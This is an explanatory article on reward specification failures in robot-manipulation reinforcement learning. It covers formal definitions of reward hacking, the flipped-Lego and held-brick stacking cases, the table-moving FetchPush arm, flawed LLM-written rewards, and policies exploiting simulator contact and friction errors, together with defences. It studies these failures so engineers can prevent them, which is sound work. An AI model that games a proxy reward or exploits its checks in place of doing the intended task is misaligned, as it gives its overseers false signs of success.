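# Reward specification failures in reinforcement learning for robot manipulation

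## What does it mean for a robot's reward to be wrong?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it try actions, scoring them with a number called the reward, and shifting it towards actions that earn higher rewards. Roboticists use it to teach arms and hands to grasp, stack, push and open things. The reward only approximates the task, so training can raise it without the robot completing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that meets an objective as written but misses the outcome its designers wanted. Neither term implies intent on the robot's part. The training algorithm adjusts a network towards whatever earned a high score, whether that score came from real progress or from a fault in the scoring.

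### One arm and one task

Suppose a robot arm on a table has a camera overhead and two blocks within reach, one red and one blue. The intended task is what its designers want it to do, which is to put the red block on top of the blue one. Several times a second, the control program receives an observation (the camera image, the joint angles and perhaps the force on the fingers) and outputs an action, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. The policy is the learned mapping from observations to actions, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability given the latest observation. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the arm succeeds, fails or runs out of time.

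After each action the training software issues a reward, which is often zero until the last step. The rewards of an episode add up to its return. In the notation of Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return,

J(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T],

where r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and E stands for the average over the episodes that π produces.

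Someone has to decide how to compute r. A simulator stores the exact position of every block, so it can calculate a ground-truth reward from the actual state of the scene. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour and lists the plain true-or-false check on the final state as available only in simulation. On a real robot, engineers infer success from imperfect sensors, so the policy maximises a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the intended task. For the stacking arm, the proxy might be one point whenever the underside of the red block is one block's height above the table.

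An arm that moves at random will almost never earn that point, so designers often add shaping rewards for partial progress, such as a little for reaching the block and a little more for gripping it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, note that these rewards can make an otherwise hopeless task learnable, but that they also replace the true objective with a proxy.

### Vision-language-action models

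Many current robots run a far more general policy called a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a single large network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs motions. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the design to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google's engineers took a language model that could already interpret images and trained it to answer an instruction with a short string of numbers encoding where the gripper should go, how it should turn and how far it should open. The robot moves a few inches, the model receives a new image, and the cycle repeats, sometimes dozens of times for one task. The model learned to control the robots by imitating people who had steered 13 of them by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months.

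In imitation learning, small errors compound, and as Amin and colleagues point out, a policy that copies demonstrations can at best perform as well as the demonstrations. Their system, built at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, adds reinforcement learning. The robot attempts the task, labels record whether each episode succeeded, and human operators sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second network learns from the labels to estimate how far the robot is from finishing, and the VLA model then trains to favour actions that the second network rates as improvements. On some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. *RL Token* (2026), from the same company, also builds reinforcement learning on a VLA model, with the learning done online, while the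 robot works.

As of late 2026, the leading systems include Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 and Physical Intelligence's π series. Parada (2026) describes the former in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable VLA model. In October, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers, who can now adapt them to their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). π0.7, a recent model in the series, folded clothes on a pair of industrial arms without having seen a folding demonstration on that hardware, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026).

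Moving from pure imitation to reinforcement learning makes it possible to get the reward wrong. Imitation has other faults, but it trains a policy only to copy people, not to raise a score.

### A definition in four numbers

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition in 2022. Take two reward functions, a proxy and the true one, and write J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns they assign to a policy. The pair is hackable if two policies π and π′ exist such that

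J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy reward ranks policy π′ above policy π, but the true reward ranks π higher. For example, a household robot has three rooms to clean, and its owner cares equally about all three, but the proxy reward counts only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

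Training the robot to increase its proxy reward moves it from the behavior in the bottom row to the behavior in the top row, so the owner gets one clean room instead of two.

A less careless proxy can still produce a reversal if the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen. If the robot always cleans a given room or always leaves it, no pair of policies produces a reversal. But a robot that tosses a coin and cleans only the attic, half the time, has an expected return of 0.5 on both measures, while a robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all probabilistic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally.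 The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum over situations and actions, so one can change how often the robot does something until a reversal appears.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that practically every reward a roboticist could write is hackable. But it shows only that there is a pair of policies where the worse one scores higher on the proxy, not that training will ever move from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is conservative and that a hackable proxy may be safe under limited optimisation. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built faulty proxies in nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. In those cases, the true reward could rise with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapse as the proxy kept rising, so a good result halfway through training is weak evidence about the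 final result.

### Where the fault can lie

A specification failure is any fault that lets the proxy reward rise without progress on the intended task. In robot manipulation, it helps to locate the fault, since that determines what engineers have to repair.

A robot's reward can be wrong because its formula does not match the task, or because a sound formula receives a false measurement. The formula can fail to match the task even when every position in the scene is known exactly. For example, a simulated arm rewarded for the height of a red Lego brick's underside raised it by flipping the brick over. A false measurement occurred in a stacking task on Krakovna's list of cases, where pressing a block against a wall sensor in a precise way kept the sensor active after contact had ended.

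The error can also lie in the simulated physics, when the simulator permits motions that no real object could make. Dharna and colleagues recount a game of hide-and-seek between simulated agents in which the hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at a certain angle and sent it through the wall. The last possible source of error is the judge, a person or trained network that evaluates the behaviour. People watching a simulated hand through one camera approved grasps that never happened, because the hand had only moved between the camera and the object. Trained networks also make errors. In *CriticHack* (2026), training on a learned judge's scores made an arm stack the wrong object more often.

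Other authors divide these failures differently. Dharna and colleagues use two categories, a flawed reward and an insufficiently constrained environment, and call the boundary between them fuzzy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute tricks with the camera angle to the environment, though one could as easily blame the person who misread the picture. Some cases fit either category. An arm meant to slide a block to a target on a table moved the table instead. An engineer could fix that by bolting down the simulated table, which treats it as a fault in the physics, or by measuring the block's movement relative to the tabletop, which treats it as a fault in the reward formula.

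### Telling it apart from ordinary failure

A reward specification has failed if the proxy reward rises while the intended outcome does not improve. Most robot failures are of a different kind. For example, a policy that drops the block and earns nothing is incompetent, and its low reward is correct. Detecting a specification failure requires measuring reward and outcome separately, which is why the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to log real task metrics apart from the training reward. The same book distinguishes reward hacking from bugs in what the policy observes, which tend to show up as unstable learning or no learning at all.

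When a policy is transferred from simulation to a real robot, its reward should be compared with the outcome in the simulator, where the reward was earned. Suppose simulated blocks grip each other slightly better than real ones, and a policy stacks them neatly in the simulator but topples them on the table. The policy failed because the simulation was inaccurate, but the reward was correct because the simulated tower stood. If the arm had earned its reward by pushing one block through the other, the reward would have been wrong, and anyone watching the simulation could have noticed before a real robot moved. Some cases are less clear, because training favours any motion that increases reward, including one that relies on the excess friction far more than a designer would have expected. Someone has to watch the video and judge how much reliance is too much.

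### A price on moving away

Engineers who distrust their reward can limit how far training follows it. The standard device is a penalty for departing from a reference policy, commonly the one training started from. Amin and colleagues write the general form for robots and Wang and colleagues give its counterpart for language models. With π₀ for the starting policy, training maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

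KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. For a given observation, it is the sum, over all actions a, of π(a) · log(π(a)/π₀(a)). It equals zero when both policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as π gives more probability to actions that π₀ rarely took. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

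The best policy under this objective is proportional to π₀(a) · exp(A(a)/β), where the advantage A(a) is the extra return from action a compared with the starting policy's average from the same situation. Suppose the starting policy flips the brick once in a hundred tries and lifts it properly otherwise, and the proxy overrates the flip by one point. The optimal share of flips then rises from 1% to about 2.7% if β is 1, and to 99.6% if β is 0.1.

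The penalty can thus suppress a bad behaviour or let it dominate, depending on a setting that the engineer has to choose without knowing how wrong the reward is. The penalty also contains no information about the task, so it would suppress a better way of lifting the brick by the same factor if that way were equally rare at the start and received the same reward. An action that has zero probability under the starting policy stays at zero, whatever its reward would be.

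### How good is the record?

The best-known collection of cases is a public list that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, maintains with contributions from the field. It held around 60 examples when Krakovna and colleagues described it in April 2020. A later copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. Most concern video games, simulated creatures and evolved programs. About seven involve a robot handling objects. One of those, in which an arm forced its disabled gripper open by hitting a box, came from evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning.

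The sources for these seven examples give little detail. The sliding table comes from a bug report on the code-sharing site GitHub. The pancake-making robot, which threw its pancake as high as possible to maximise the time off the ground, comes from a demonstration project with an animation. The wall sensor example comes from a couple of sentences in a paper on learning from demonstrations. Such sources can show that a behaviour occurred, and often why, but they rarely include how many training runs showed it or how the reward changed during training.

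Such stories usually spread by word of mouth, and nobody can tell how accurate they are, so Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 accounts, 16 of them new, mostly from the scientists who did the work. Only one of the twelve accounts in their chapter on reward hacking concerns manipulation, and it is the 2017 case of the hand in front of the camera.

Every collection of this sort also favours cases that someone noticed and found worth retelling. It is unlikely to include a policy that gained a few points because a sensor slightly inflated its reward, and no one has counted the training runs in which nothing went wrong. The lists therefore cannot show how often failures occur. Controlled comparisons can begin to estimate this. *CriticHack*, one of the few for robot arms, repeats training under different rewards and counts the wrong-object failures in each.

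## How do hand-written rewards for grasping and stacking go wrong?

The flipped Lego brick comes from a simulation study at DeepMind. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained an arm to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and a three-fingered gripper. Twenty times a second, the policy received the joint angles and the exact positions of both bricks from the simulator, then set the speed of every joint. An episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The failures described below came from the reward formula and from what the arm could learn under it, not from faulty sensors, since the simulator supplied exact positions.

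The team first tried a reward of 1 for every step in which one brick sat on the other, and 0 otherwise. No arm learned the full task this way, so the team added rewards for the stages leading up to a stack.

| Stage | What the simulator checked | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Distance from the fingertips to the first brick | Up to 0.125 |
| Grasping | First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
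| Carrying | Distance from the grasped brick to the stacking site | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Stacking | First brick stacked on the second | 1.0 |

With only the grasping and stacking rewards, the arms slowly learned to grasp. Adding a flat reward of 0.125 for bringing the fingers near the brick sped this up, but the arms still got no further than grasping. They learned to stack only with the full set of rewards, in which the reaching and carrying rewards rise smoothly with progress. The finished policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 attempts from random starting positions.

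The team had several surprises while designing these rewards. The paper gives three examples in one sentence and shows them on video, but does not report how often each occurred.

### A bad grip and a flipped brick

In one failure, the arm learned a grip that was useless for stacking. The grasping reward is the same for every grip that lifts the brick, so a grip with the fingers wrapped around the underside, for instance, would earn as much as one that left the underside clear. The difference matters only when the brick has to fit onto the other one, and a policy that has never completed a stack has no experience of that.

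In another case, the arm flipped the brick over and collected the grasping reward. Popov and colleagues justify the height test in their reward table by saying that such a height is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That depends on which point of the brick the simulator measures. Flipping the brick raises a point on its underside from table level to a full brick's height above the table, but hardly changes the height of a point at its centre. Popov and colleagues write only that they used the wrong reference point, and Krakovna and colleagues identify it as the bottom face.

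The two accounts differ on which reward the flip earned. Krakovna and colleagues treat it as a flaw in the definition of a finished stack. They suggest also requiring the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. In the original paper, the flip earned the reward for grasping, an intermediate step. The stricter definition would rule out the flip in either case, but an arm could still meet it by pressing the red brick against the blue one and never letting go.

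### Holding on to the brick

In the remaining failure, the arm never let go of the brick because it lost the grasping reward as soon as it opened its fingers, before it could earn anything for stacking.

A calculation shows how strong this effect can be. It is an illustration that uses the reward values from the table and an invented release time. Suppose the arm is holding the brick directly above its target with 100 steps left. If it holds still, it earns 0.5 per step, or 50 in total. If it lets go, it earns nothing for 10 steps while the brick settles. With probability p the bricks end up stacked, and the arm earns 1 per step for the remaining 90 steps. Otherwise the brick falls, and the arm earns nothing more. Releasing therefore earns 90p on average, which exceeds 50 only if

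p > 50/90 ≈ 0.56.

The threshold rises as time runs out. With 30 steps left, p must exceed 0.75, and with 20 steps left, stacking only breaks even if success is certain. Training usually also discounts later rewards, which raises the threshold further. At a discount of 1% per step, the threshold with 100 steps left rises to about 0.59.

An arm that has just learned to lift a brick will rarely place it correctly, so holding it earns more reward than trying to place it. As training shifts the policy towards holding, the arm tries to release the brick less often and has fewer chances to improve at placing it.

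A skilled arm would score higher by releasing the brick. When Popov and colleagues trained the stacking step separately, starting with the brick already in the gripper, the arm succeeded 98.2% of the time. At that rate, releasing would earn about 88 in the illustration, against 50 for holding, so the highest-scoring policy under this reward does stack the bricks. Stacking would also have scored higher than the flip, earning 1 per step instead of 0.25. Both arms had settled on a behaviour that scored better than anything else they had learned so far. A designer who checks only what the best possible policy would do can miss such failures.

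### Rewarding progress only once

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to reward progress without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s of the scene a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher the closer the scene is to the goal. When an action takes the scene from state s to state s′, the arm receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

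Here γ is the discount factor, a number equal to or just below 1. Training multiplies a reward by γ for each step the reward is delayed. The arm gains reward when it makes progress and, apart from the discount, loses the same amount when it undoes that progress.

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over an episode that runs from state s₀ to a final state s_T, discounting each by its delay:

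[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the only term left is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. For any given start, the extra reward therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

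Applied to the stacking arm, this removes the reason to keep holding. Suppose γ = 1 and the potential is 0 when the brick is on the table, 0.25 when it is in the gripper and 0.5 when it is above its target. Lifting and carrying the brick earn a one-time total of 0.5, and holding it still for another 100 steps earns nothing more. The arm loses that 0.5 by the end of the episode whatever it does. The expected reward is now 90p for releasing and 0 for holding, so releasing is better if there is any chance of success.

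The same formula would have helped with a soccer robot described in *Specification Gaming Examples*. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball, and it learned to vibrate against the ball to touch it as often as possible. If the potential had depended on contact, each loss of contact would have subtracted as much reward as the next touch added.

Most designers do without this guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as adding bonuses for subgoals by hand. A bonus that the robot can earn only once cannot accumulate, though it may still change which route to the goal scores highest. A bonus given at every time step is riskier because it can favour policies that delay finishing the task.

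Potential-based shaping cannot fix a wrong definition of success, because it preserves the best policy under the original reward. Suppose the team had defined stacking by the height of the brick's underside. Flipping the brick would then have earned the full reward sooner and more reliably than stacking it, and no choice of potential would have changed that. The theorem also does not guarantee that an arm with a limited number of attempts will find the best policy.

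### Rewarding only success

The designer can also drop the intermediate rewards. Researchers call a reward sparse if it depends only on success, and dense if it gives feedback at nearly every step. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), each added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit, while a sparse reward is simple to specify and allows solutions the designer had not thought of. With a sparse reward and a correct test for stacked bricks, the Lego arm would have earned nothing for gripping a brick badly, flipping it or holding it indefinitely.

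The first reward makes exploration slow. Every attempt earns the same until the arm succeeds by chance, so training has no basis for favouring one attempt over another. Suppose that an untrained arm grasps the brick in one episode out of a thousand, and that one in a thousand of those grasps leads to a stack. The arm would then need about a million episodes, or 87 days of continuous motion, to complete its first stack. Popov and colleagues trained their successful policies in under ten million steps, which is fewer than 67,000 episodes.

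The sparse reward worked when each episode started at a random point along a successful run by an already trained policy, because the arm was then often only a few movements from success. Every arm learned the full task within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots, without any shaping reward. A simpler version, in which some episodes began with the brick already in the gripper, improved the results with the shaped rewards but still failed with the sparse one. The method requires a trained policy or a human demonstrator that can already do at least part of the task.

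### The arm that moved the table

Another way to cope with sparse rewards is hindsight experience replay. After a failed attempt, the training software treats the place where the block ended up as the target, so the attempt counts as a success. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* announced code for this method and a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. By default, the arm receives −1 for each step in which the goal is unmet and 0 once it is met. OpenAI also offered dense rewards but recommended the sparse ones as more realistic for robotics.

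In one of these tasks, FetchPush, the arm moved the table instead of sliding the block to its target. *Specification Gaming Examples* credits the 2018 report to Chopra and notes that the arm had trained with hindsight experience replay.

In the current version of FetchPush, according to the Farama Foundation, the block has reached its target when it is less than 5 cm away. The dense version of the reward is the negative of the distance between the block and the target. Neither formula includes the position of the table. If the target is a fixed point in the room and the block rests on the table, sliding the table can bring the block to the target just as pushing the block can. A person asked to slide a block across a table would assume that the table should stay where it is, but the reward doesn't include that requirement.

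Hindsight experience replay may have made the problem worse, since it counts any final position of the block as a success for some target, however the block got there. A sparse reward would have been no safer than a dense one in this case. It offers no partial rewards to collect, but its test for success can be just as incomplete.

### Rewards written by language models

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a poll in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. The paper's system uses a language model that can write code, originally OpenAI's GPT-4, to design the rewards instead.

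The language model receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the robot and the scene. It writes 16 candidate reward functions as short programs. The system trains a policy with each one in simulation, then scores each policy with a fixed measure of task performance, F. It gives the language model the best candidate, its score and a record of how each term in the reward changed during training, and requests 16 new versions. After five rounds, the system keeps the reward function whose policy scored highest on F. The rewards found this way outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, many of them for robot hands.

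People still have to write F. On the study's 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, F is a sparse reward that only checks whether the task succeeded. The language model therefore supplies the shaping, while a person defines success. If F had measured the height of a brick's underside, the search would have picked the rewards that best taught an arm to flip bricks.

Later systems search more efficiently but still select rewards by the benchmark's own measure. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model three roles: trying unusual terms, stabilising the best reward so far, and combining good ones. It keeps the five best rewards from all earlier rounds. On a task with an arm and a cabinet, its policies scored 1.0 on the benchmark's measure, compared with 0.38 for Eureka, 0.12 for the human-written reward and 0 for the sparse one.

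Selection by F protects against some of the faults in the Lego study. A reward that taught an arm to hold a brick forever would produce no stacks, so it would score badly and the system would discard it. When a language model writes a reward once and nobody tests the result, such faults can get through. Wang, Tang and colleagues examined rewards that the model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote, mostly for simple grid worlds in which an agent fetches keys and opens doors. The two most common faults were misunderstanding the simulator's variables and what they call reward flooding, in which shaping rewards accumulate while the task remains undone. In one grid world, the agent succeeded 64% of the time with no shaping and 38% with the generated reward. These settings are far simpler than manipulation, but the flooding closely resembles what happened when the Lego arm kept holding its brick.

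*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces the automatic score with a person who watches videos of the trained policy and describes what is wrong. Even before any feedback, the rewards written by the language model matched or beat expert-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. No reward written in a single attempt reliably taught the robot to stack a cube, but two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the model had seen an example of an expert's reward for another task. The same amount of feedback helped less when the first draft was poorer.

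### What the generated rewards leave out

If F measures only success, it gives no credit for gentle or smooth motion, and dropping a reward term that encourages such motion may even raise the score. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy can often score higher in simulation by overexerting the robot's motors or moving unnaturally, so Eureka's search tends to favour rewards that don't penalise such behaviour.

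They tested this on a four-legged robot. With Eureka's original instructions, the trained robot ran at 1.83 metres per second in simulation, dragging its hip and three of its feet along the ground. On the real machine, the same policy fell face-first at the starting line. When the researchers also asked the language model for steady and smooth movement, the resulting policy reached 1.21 metres per second on the real machine. Selecting by simulated speed would have ruled it out, because it ran slightly slower in simulation, at 1.70 metres per second.

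Nobody seems to have published an equally direct comparison for an arm, but the same study includes a robot hand that turns a cube in its palm. The researchers print both the human-written reward and the language model's, though in this case they had asked for smooth and steady behaviour.

| Term | Human-written reward | Generated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the cube | At most 0.31 per step | At most 1.25 per step |
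| Dropping the cube | −10 | −5 |
| Cube sliding in the palm | Penalty | Larger penalty |
| Fingers far from their starting pose | Penalty | Larger penalty |
| Motor torque | Penalty | None |
| Work done by the motors | Penalty | None |

The generated reward has no penalty for effort. It also penalizes a drop lightly relative to its reward for fast turning. The drop penalty cancels the reward from 32 steps of the best-rewarded turning under the human formula, but from only 4 steps under the generated one, not counting the turning time that the hand loses in both cases.

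In 20-second trials on a real hand, the best policy trained with the generated reward turned the cube almost three times as far as the human-designed policy and never dropped it. But across all 16 policies trained with the generated reward, the cube stayed in the hand for an average of 16.3 seconds, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20. The generated reward's weaker penalty for dropping the cube may have contributed to the shorter average. The policies also trained under different variations of the simulated physics, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

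Human designers do not always include terms for smooth movement either, but experts who work on robot hands often do. For example, the human-written baseline in *Text2Touch* (2025), a study that uses language models to write rewards for hands with touch sensors, has separate smoothness terms for the hand and the object.

Leaving out a requirement can even make a generated reward look better. On a door-opening task, one of the rewards that Xie and colleagues generated outperformed the expert's. They read the code and found that it omitted the last stage, in which the robot steadies the door, which made the task easier to learn. They also describe a hypothetical robot that is told to open a cabinet and could pull either the handle or the edge of the door. Both methods open the cabinet, but pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot. A success test that checks only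 how far the door has moved would score them equally.

Adding a force penalty brings back the problem of choosing its size. Ma and colleagues warn that if a safety term outweighs the other reward terms, the robot may become so cautious that it no longer does the task. Engineers can instead limit force with a constraint separate from the reward. Either way, they need to measure the forces, and *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) found that the field still had no standard way to evaluate whether a robot's contact forces are safe.

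## How do policies exploit errors in a physics simulator?

If the simulated physics is wrong, training can reward behavior that could never happen in reality, even when the simulator supplies exact positions and the reward formula matches the task. In manipulation, these errors usually involve contact, because grasping, pushing and inserting all depend on how objects touch, which simulators only approximate.

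### How an engine separates two objects

A physics engine is the part of a simulator that computes how objects move. Engines such as PhysX and MuJoCo mostly treat objects as rigid bodies, which never bend or compress. As NVIDIA's *Physics Simulation Fundamentals* explains, the engine advances in discrete time steps. Each step starts from the current state of the objects and from inputs such as the motor torques a policy requests. A step usually covers a few milliseconds and goes roughly as follows:

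1. The engine updates each object's velocity to account for gravity and the motors.
2. It compares the objects' shapes and lists every pair that touches or overlaps, with the depth of the overlap.
3. A program called the contact solver computes pushes that stop objects from moving further into each other, apply friction, and separate any that already overlap.
4. The engine moves every object to its new position.

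Overlaps arise partly because the engine looks for contact only once per step. A finger moving at 2 metres per second travels 8 mm in a 4 ms step, so it can be inside a block before the engine detects anything. Real objects resist being pressed together, and the energy that drives them apart again comes from whatever pressed them. In a simulator an overlap can appear at no cost, yet the push that removes it still sets the objects moving. Removing an overlap of depth d within one step of length Δt requires a speed of

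v = d/Δt.

NVIDIA's physics engine, PhysX, tries to separate overlapping objects within a single step. The "Overlapping objects explode" entry in NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* attributes the explosions to this and recommends limiting the separation speed. MuJoCo spreads the correction over several steps, so it pushes objects apart more gently.

### A can thrown out of its basket

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such pushes decide whether a robot succeeds. Most of the tests used RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks that runs on PhysX. In one episode, the policy LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it, and it flew out of the basket. The can weighed 10 grams, so the simulator's error had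 added about 2.4 joules, enough to lift it some 25 metres.

The overlap that caused this was false. Across 99 such events in the can task, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm between the can and the basket, but in the 35 episodes that the team traced, the pieces reported as overlapping were typically 15 mm apart. When this version of PhysX computes distances, it treats triangles below a fixed size as having no area, and small pieces of a thin basket wall fall below that size. Removing a 21.5 mm overlap in one 4 ms step implies a speed of 0.0215/0.004 ≈ 5.4 m/s, close to the measured change of 4.36 m/s.

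The team's auditing tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step and flags any object that speeds up at a contact more than gravity or the robot could cause. Zhou and colleagues call this unexplained acceleration a contact artifact. SimuGuard then rebuilds the scene and repeats the recorded motor commands exactly, so researchers can change one setting and see whether the outcome changes.

LingBot-VA failed 44 of 260 episodes on five tasks that involve stacking bowls or putting things into thin-walled containers. An artifact occurred in 40 of the failures and 19 of the successes. Zhou and colleagues replayed these 59 episodes with the separation speed limited to 1 metre per second around the moment of the artifact. In the replays, 21 failures became successes and 10 successes became failures, which gives a corrected success rate of 87.3%, up from 83.1%. The artifacts had therefore changed the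 result in about half of the episodes that contained one.

SimuGuard also found objects stuck to an open gripper on another benchmark, RoboLab. A simple rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes because an object kept moving with the fingers after they had opened. The team watched 20 of the flagged episodes, and in 10 the object did stick to the gripper or pass through it.

### From scoring errors to exploits

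These ejections are scoring errors rather than reward hacking, because the policies had finished training before the tests and nothing suggests that they had learned to cause the ejections. Ejections also occurred in RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which use the exact positions of the objects. On the can task, 16 of 22 failed demonstrations included an ejection.

Reinforcement learning on the same physics would train the policy on these false results. LingBot-VA met an artifact in 23% of its episodes on the five tasks, so a learning policy would meet them frequently. It would often lose reward for a correct placement and learn to avoid placing objects that way. But an ejected can sometimes landed back in the basket, and training would favour release positions that made this more likely. A reward for how high or how far an object travels would be even more vulnerable to these artifacts.

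Evolutionary search has exploited the way a physics engine pushes overlapping bodies apart. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes soft simulated creatures selected for moving quickly. To reduce computing time, their simulator took longer time steps when a body had fewer cells. The search produced creatures with only a few cells, whose undersides sank into the floor between steps. The engine pushed them back out, which added energy and made them vibrate across the ground.

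*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that policies can exploit overlaps between objects, spurious pushes from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. Engineers' choices of time step, object shapes and solver settings determine which of these errors a policy can find. Some training runs put almost no limit on how fast the simulator pushes overlapping objects apart. *InterPrior* (2026), which trains simulated humanoids to handle objects, lists a limit of 100 metres per second, enough to remove more than 80 cm of overlap in a single step. The team reduced overlaps by adding a 1 cm margin around each object, because a more accurate solver would have taken too much computing time.

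### Grasps that work only in simulation

Several of the learned exploits reported for robot arms and hands depend on friction. Two surfaces in contact start to slide when the sideways force exceeds the friction coefficient μ times the force pressing them together. OmniReset, a training system from early 2026, gave its gripper pads a coefficient of 100, so a pad pressing with 1 newton could hold up a 10 kg object.

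*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), which built on OmniReset, found that high friction made training easy but was a significant reason why policies failed on real robots. In simulation, any grasp that pressed on an object at all succeeded, and the object stayed fixed between the pads even when the grip was physically implausible. Lowering the friction removed these grasps, but policies then struggled to learn anything. The team tried friction coefficients of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 on a rod-insertion task and used 2 because it was the only value that trained stably. Like a shaping reward, high friction made the task learnable but also gave the policy something to exploit.

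According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), robot-hand policies that learn to pick objects up from a table frequently exploit simulated physics, typically unrealistic friction, and then fail on real hardware. The paper calls this reward hacking and addresses it with a training set-up that skips the interactions before the grasp. *Real-IKEA* (2026) describes a "friction trap" in opening furniture. A policy trained with simplified handle shapes learns to pull by friction alone, which fails against real resistance, while one trained with accurate shapes learns to hook the handle.

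The older case of the disabled gripper is harder to classify as a simulator error. In 2015, Ecarlat and colleagues used an evolutionary search to collect as many ways as possible for an arm to move a small box around a table. In a follow-up, they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily. Instead, the search found a motion in which the arm pushed the box towards its own base, then swept quickly across the table and hit it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts that the blow forced the fingers open and they closed on the box. If a blow could also force the real gripper open, the simulated physics was right and the researchers were wrong to assume that a disabled gripper stays shut. The account mentions no test on a real arm.

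### Discounting attempts in which parts overlap

A designer can leave the engine alone and change what training learns from it. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, trained an arm to insert pegs into holes with 0.5 to 0.6 mm of clearance. After each episode, a separate program sampled 1,000 points on and inside the peg and measured how far any of them had entered the solid part of the socket. If the deepest overlap d exceeded 1 mm, training ignored the episode. Otherwise, it multiplied the episode's return by

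w = 1 − tanh(d/ε),

where ε sets how quickly the weight falls. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so an episode without overlap keeps its full return. If ε were 1 mm, an overlap of 0.5 mm would reduce the return to about 54%.

With both rules, the policies succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of simulated attempts, depending on how much overlap the researchers allowed in a successful attempt. With only one rule or neither, the success rate stayed below 40%. On a real robot, the full system had success rates of 83% to 99% over 600 trials of picking, placing and inserting.

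Tang and colleagues introduced the method because policies can exploit inaccurate collisions, but their comparison doesn't show that the uncorrected policy had found an exploit that increased its return. That policy succeeded less than 40% of the time even when insertions with deep overlaps counted as successes. The inaccurate collisions may simply have made learning harder. Multiplying the return discourages overlap only when the return is positive. With a reward of −1 per step until success, like the default in the block-pushing task, it would raise the return of an episode with overlap.

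### Changing the physics

Randomised physics is a common defence. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as training over a range of simulated conditions, such as different frictions, payloads and delays. If a trick earns reward R when it works and nothing otherwise, and it works in a fraction q of the simulated conditions, its average reward is qR. Training still favours the trick if qR exceeds the reward for doing the task properly. A grip that needs a friction coefficient of 100 would rarely earn the reward if most conditions used a coefficient near 1.

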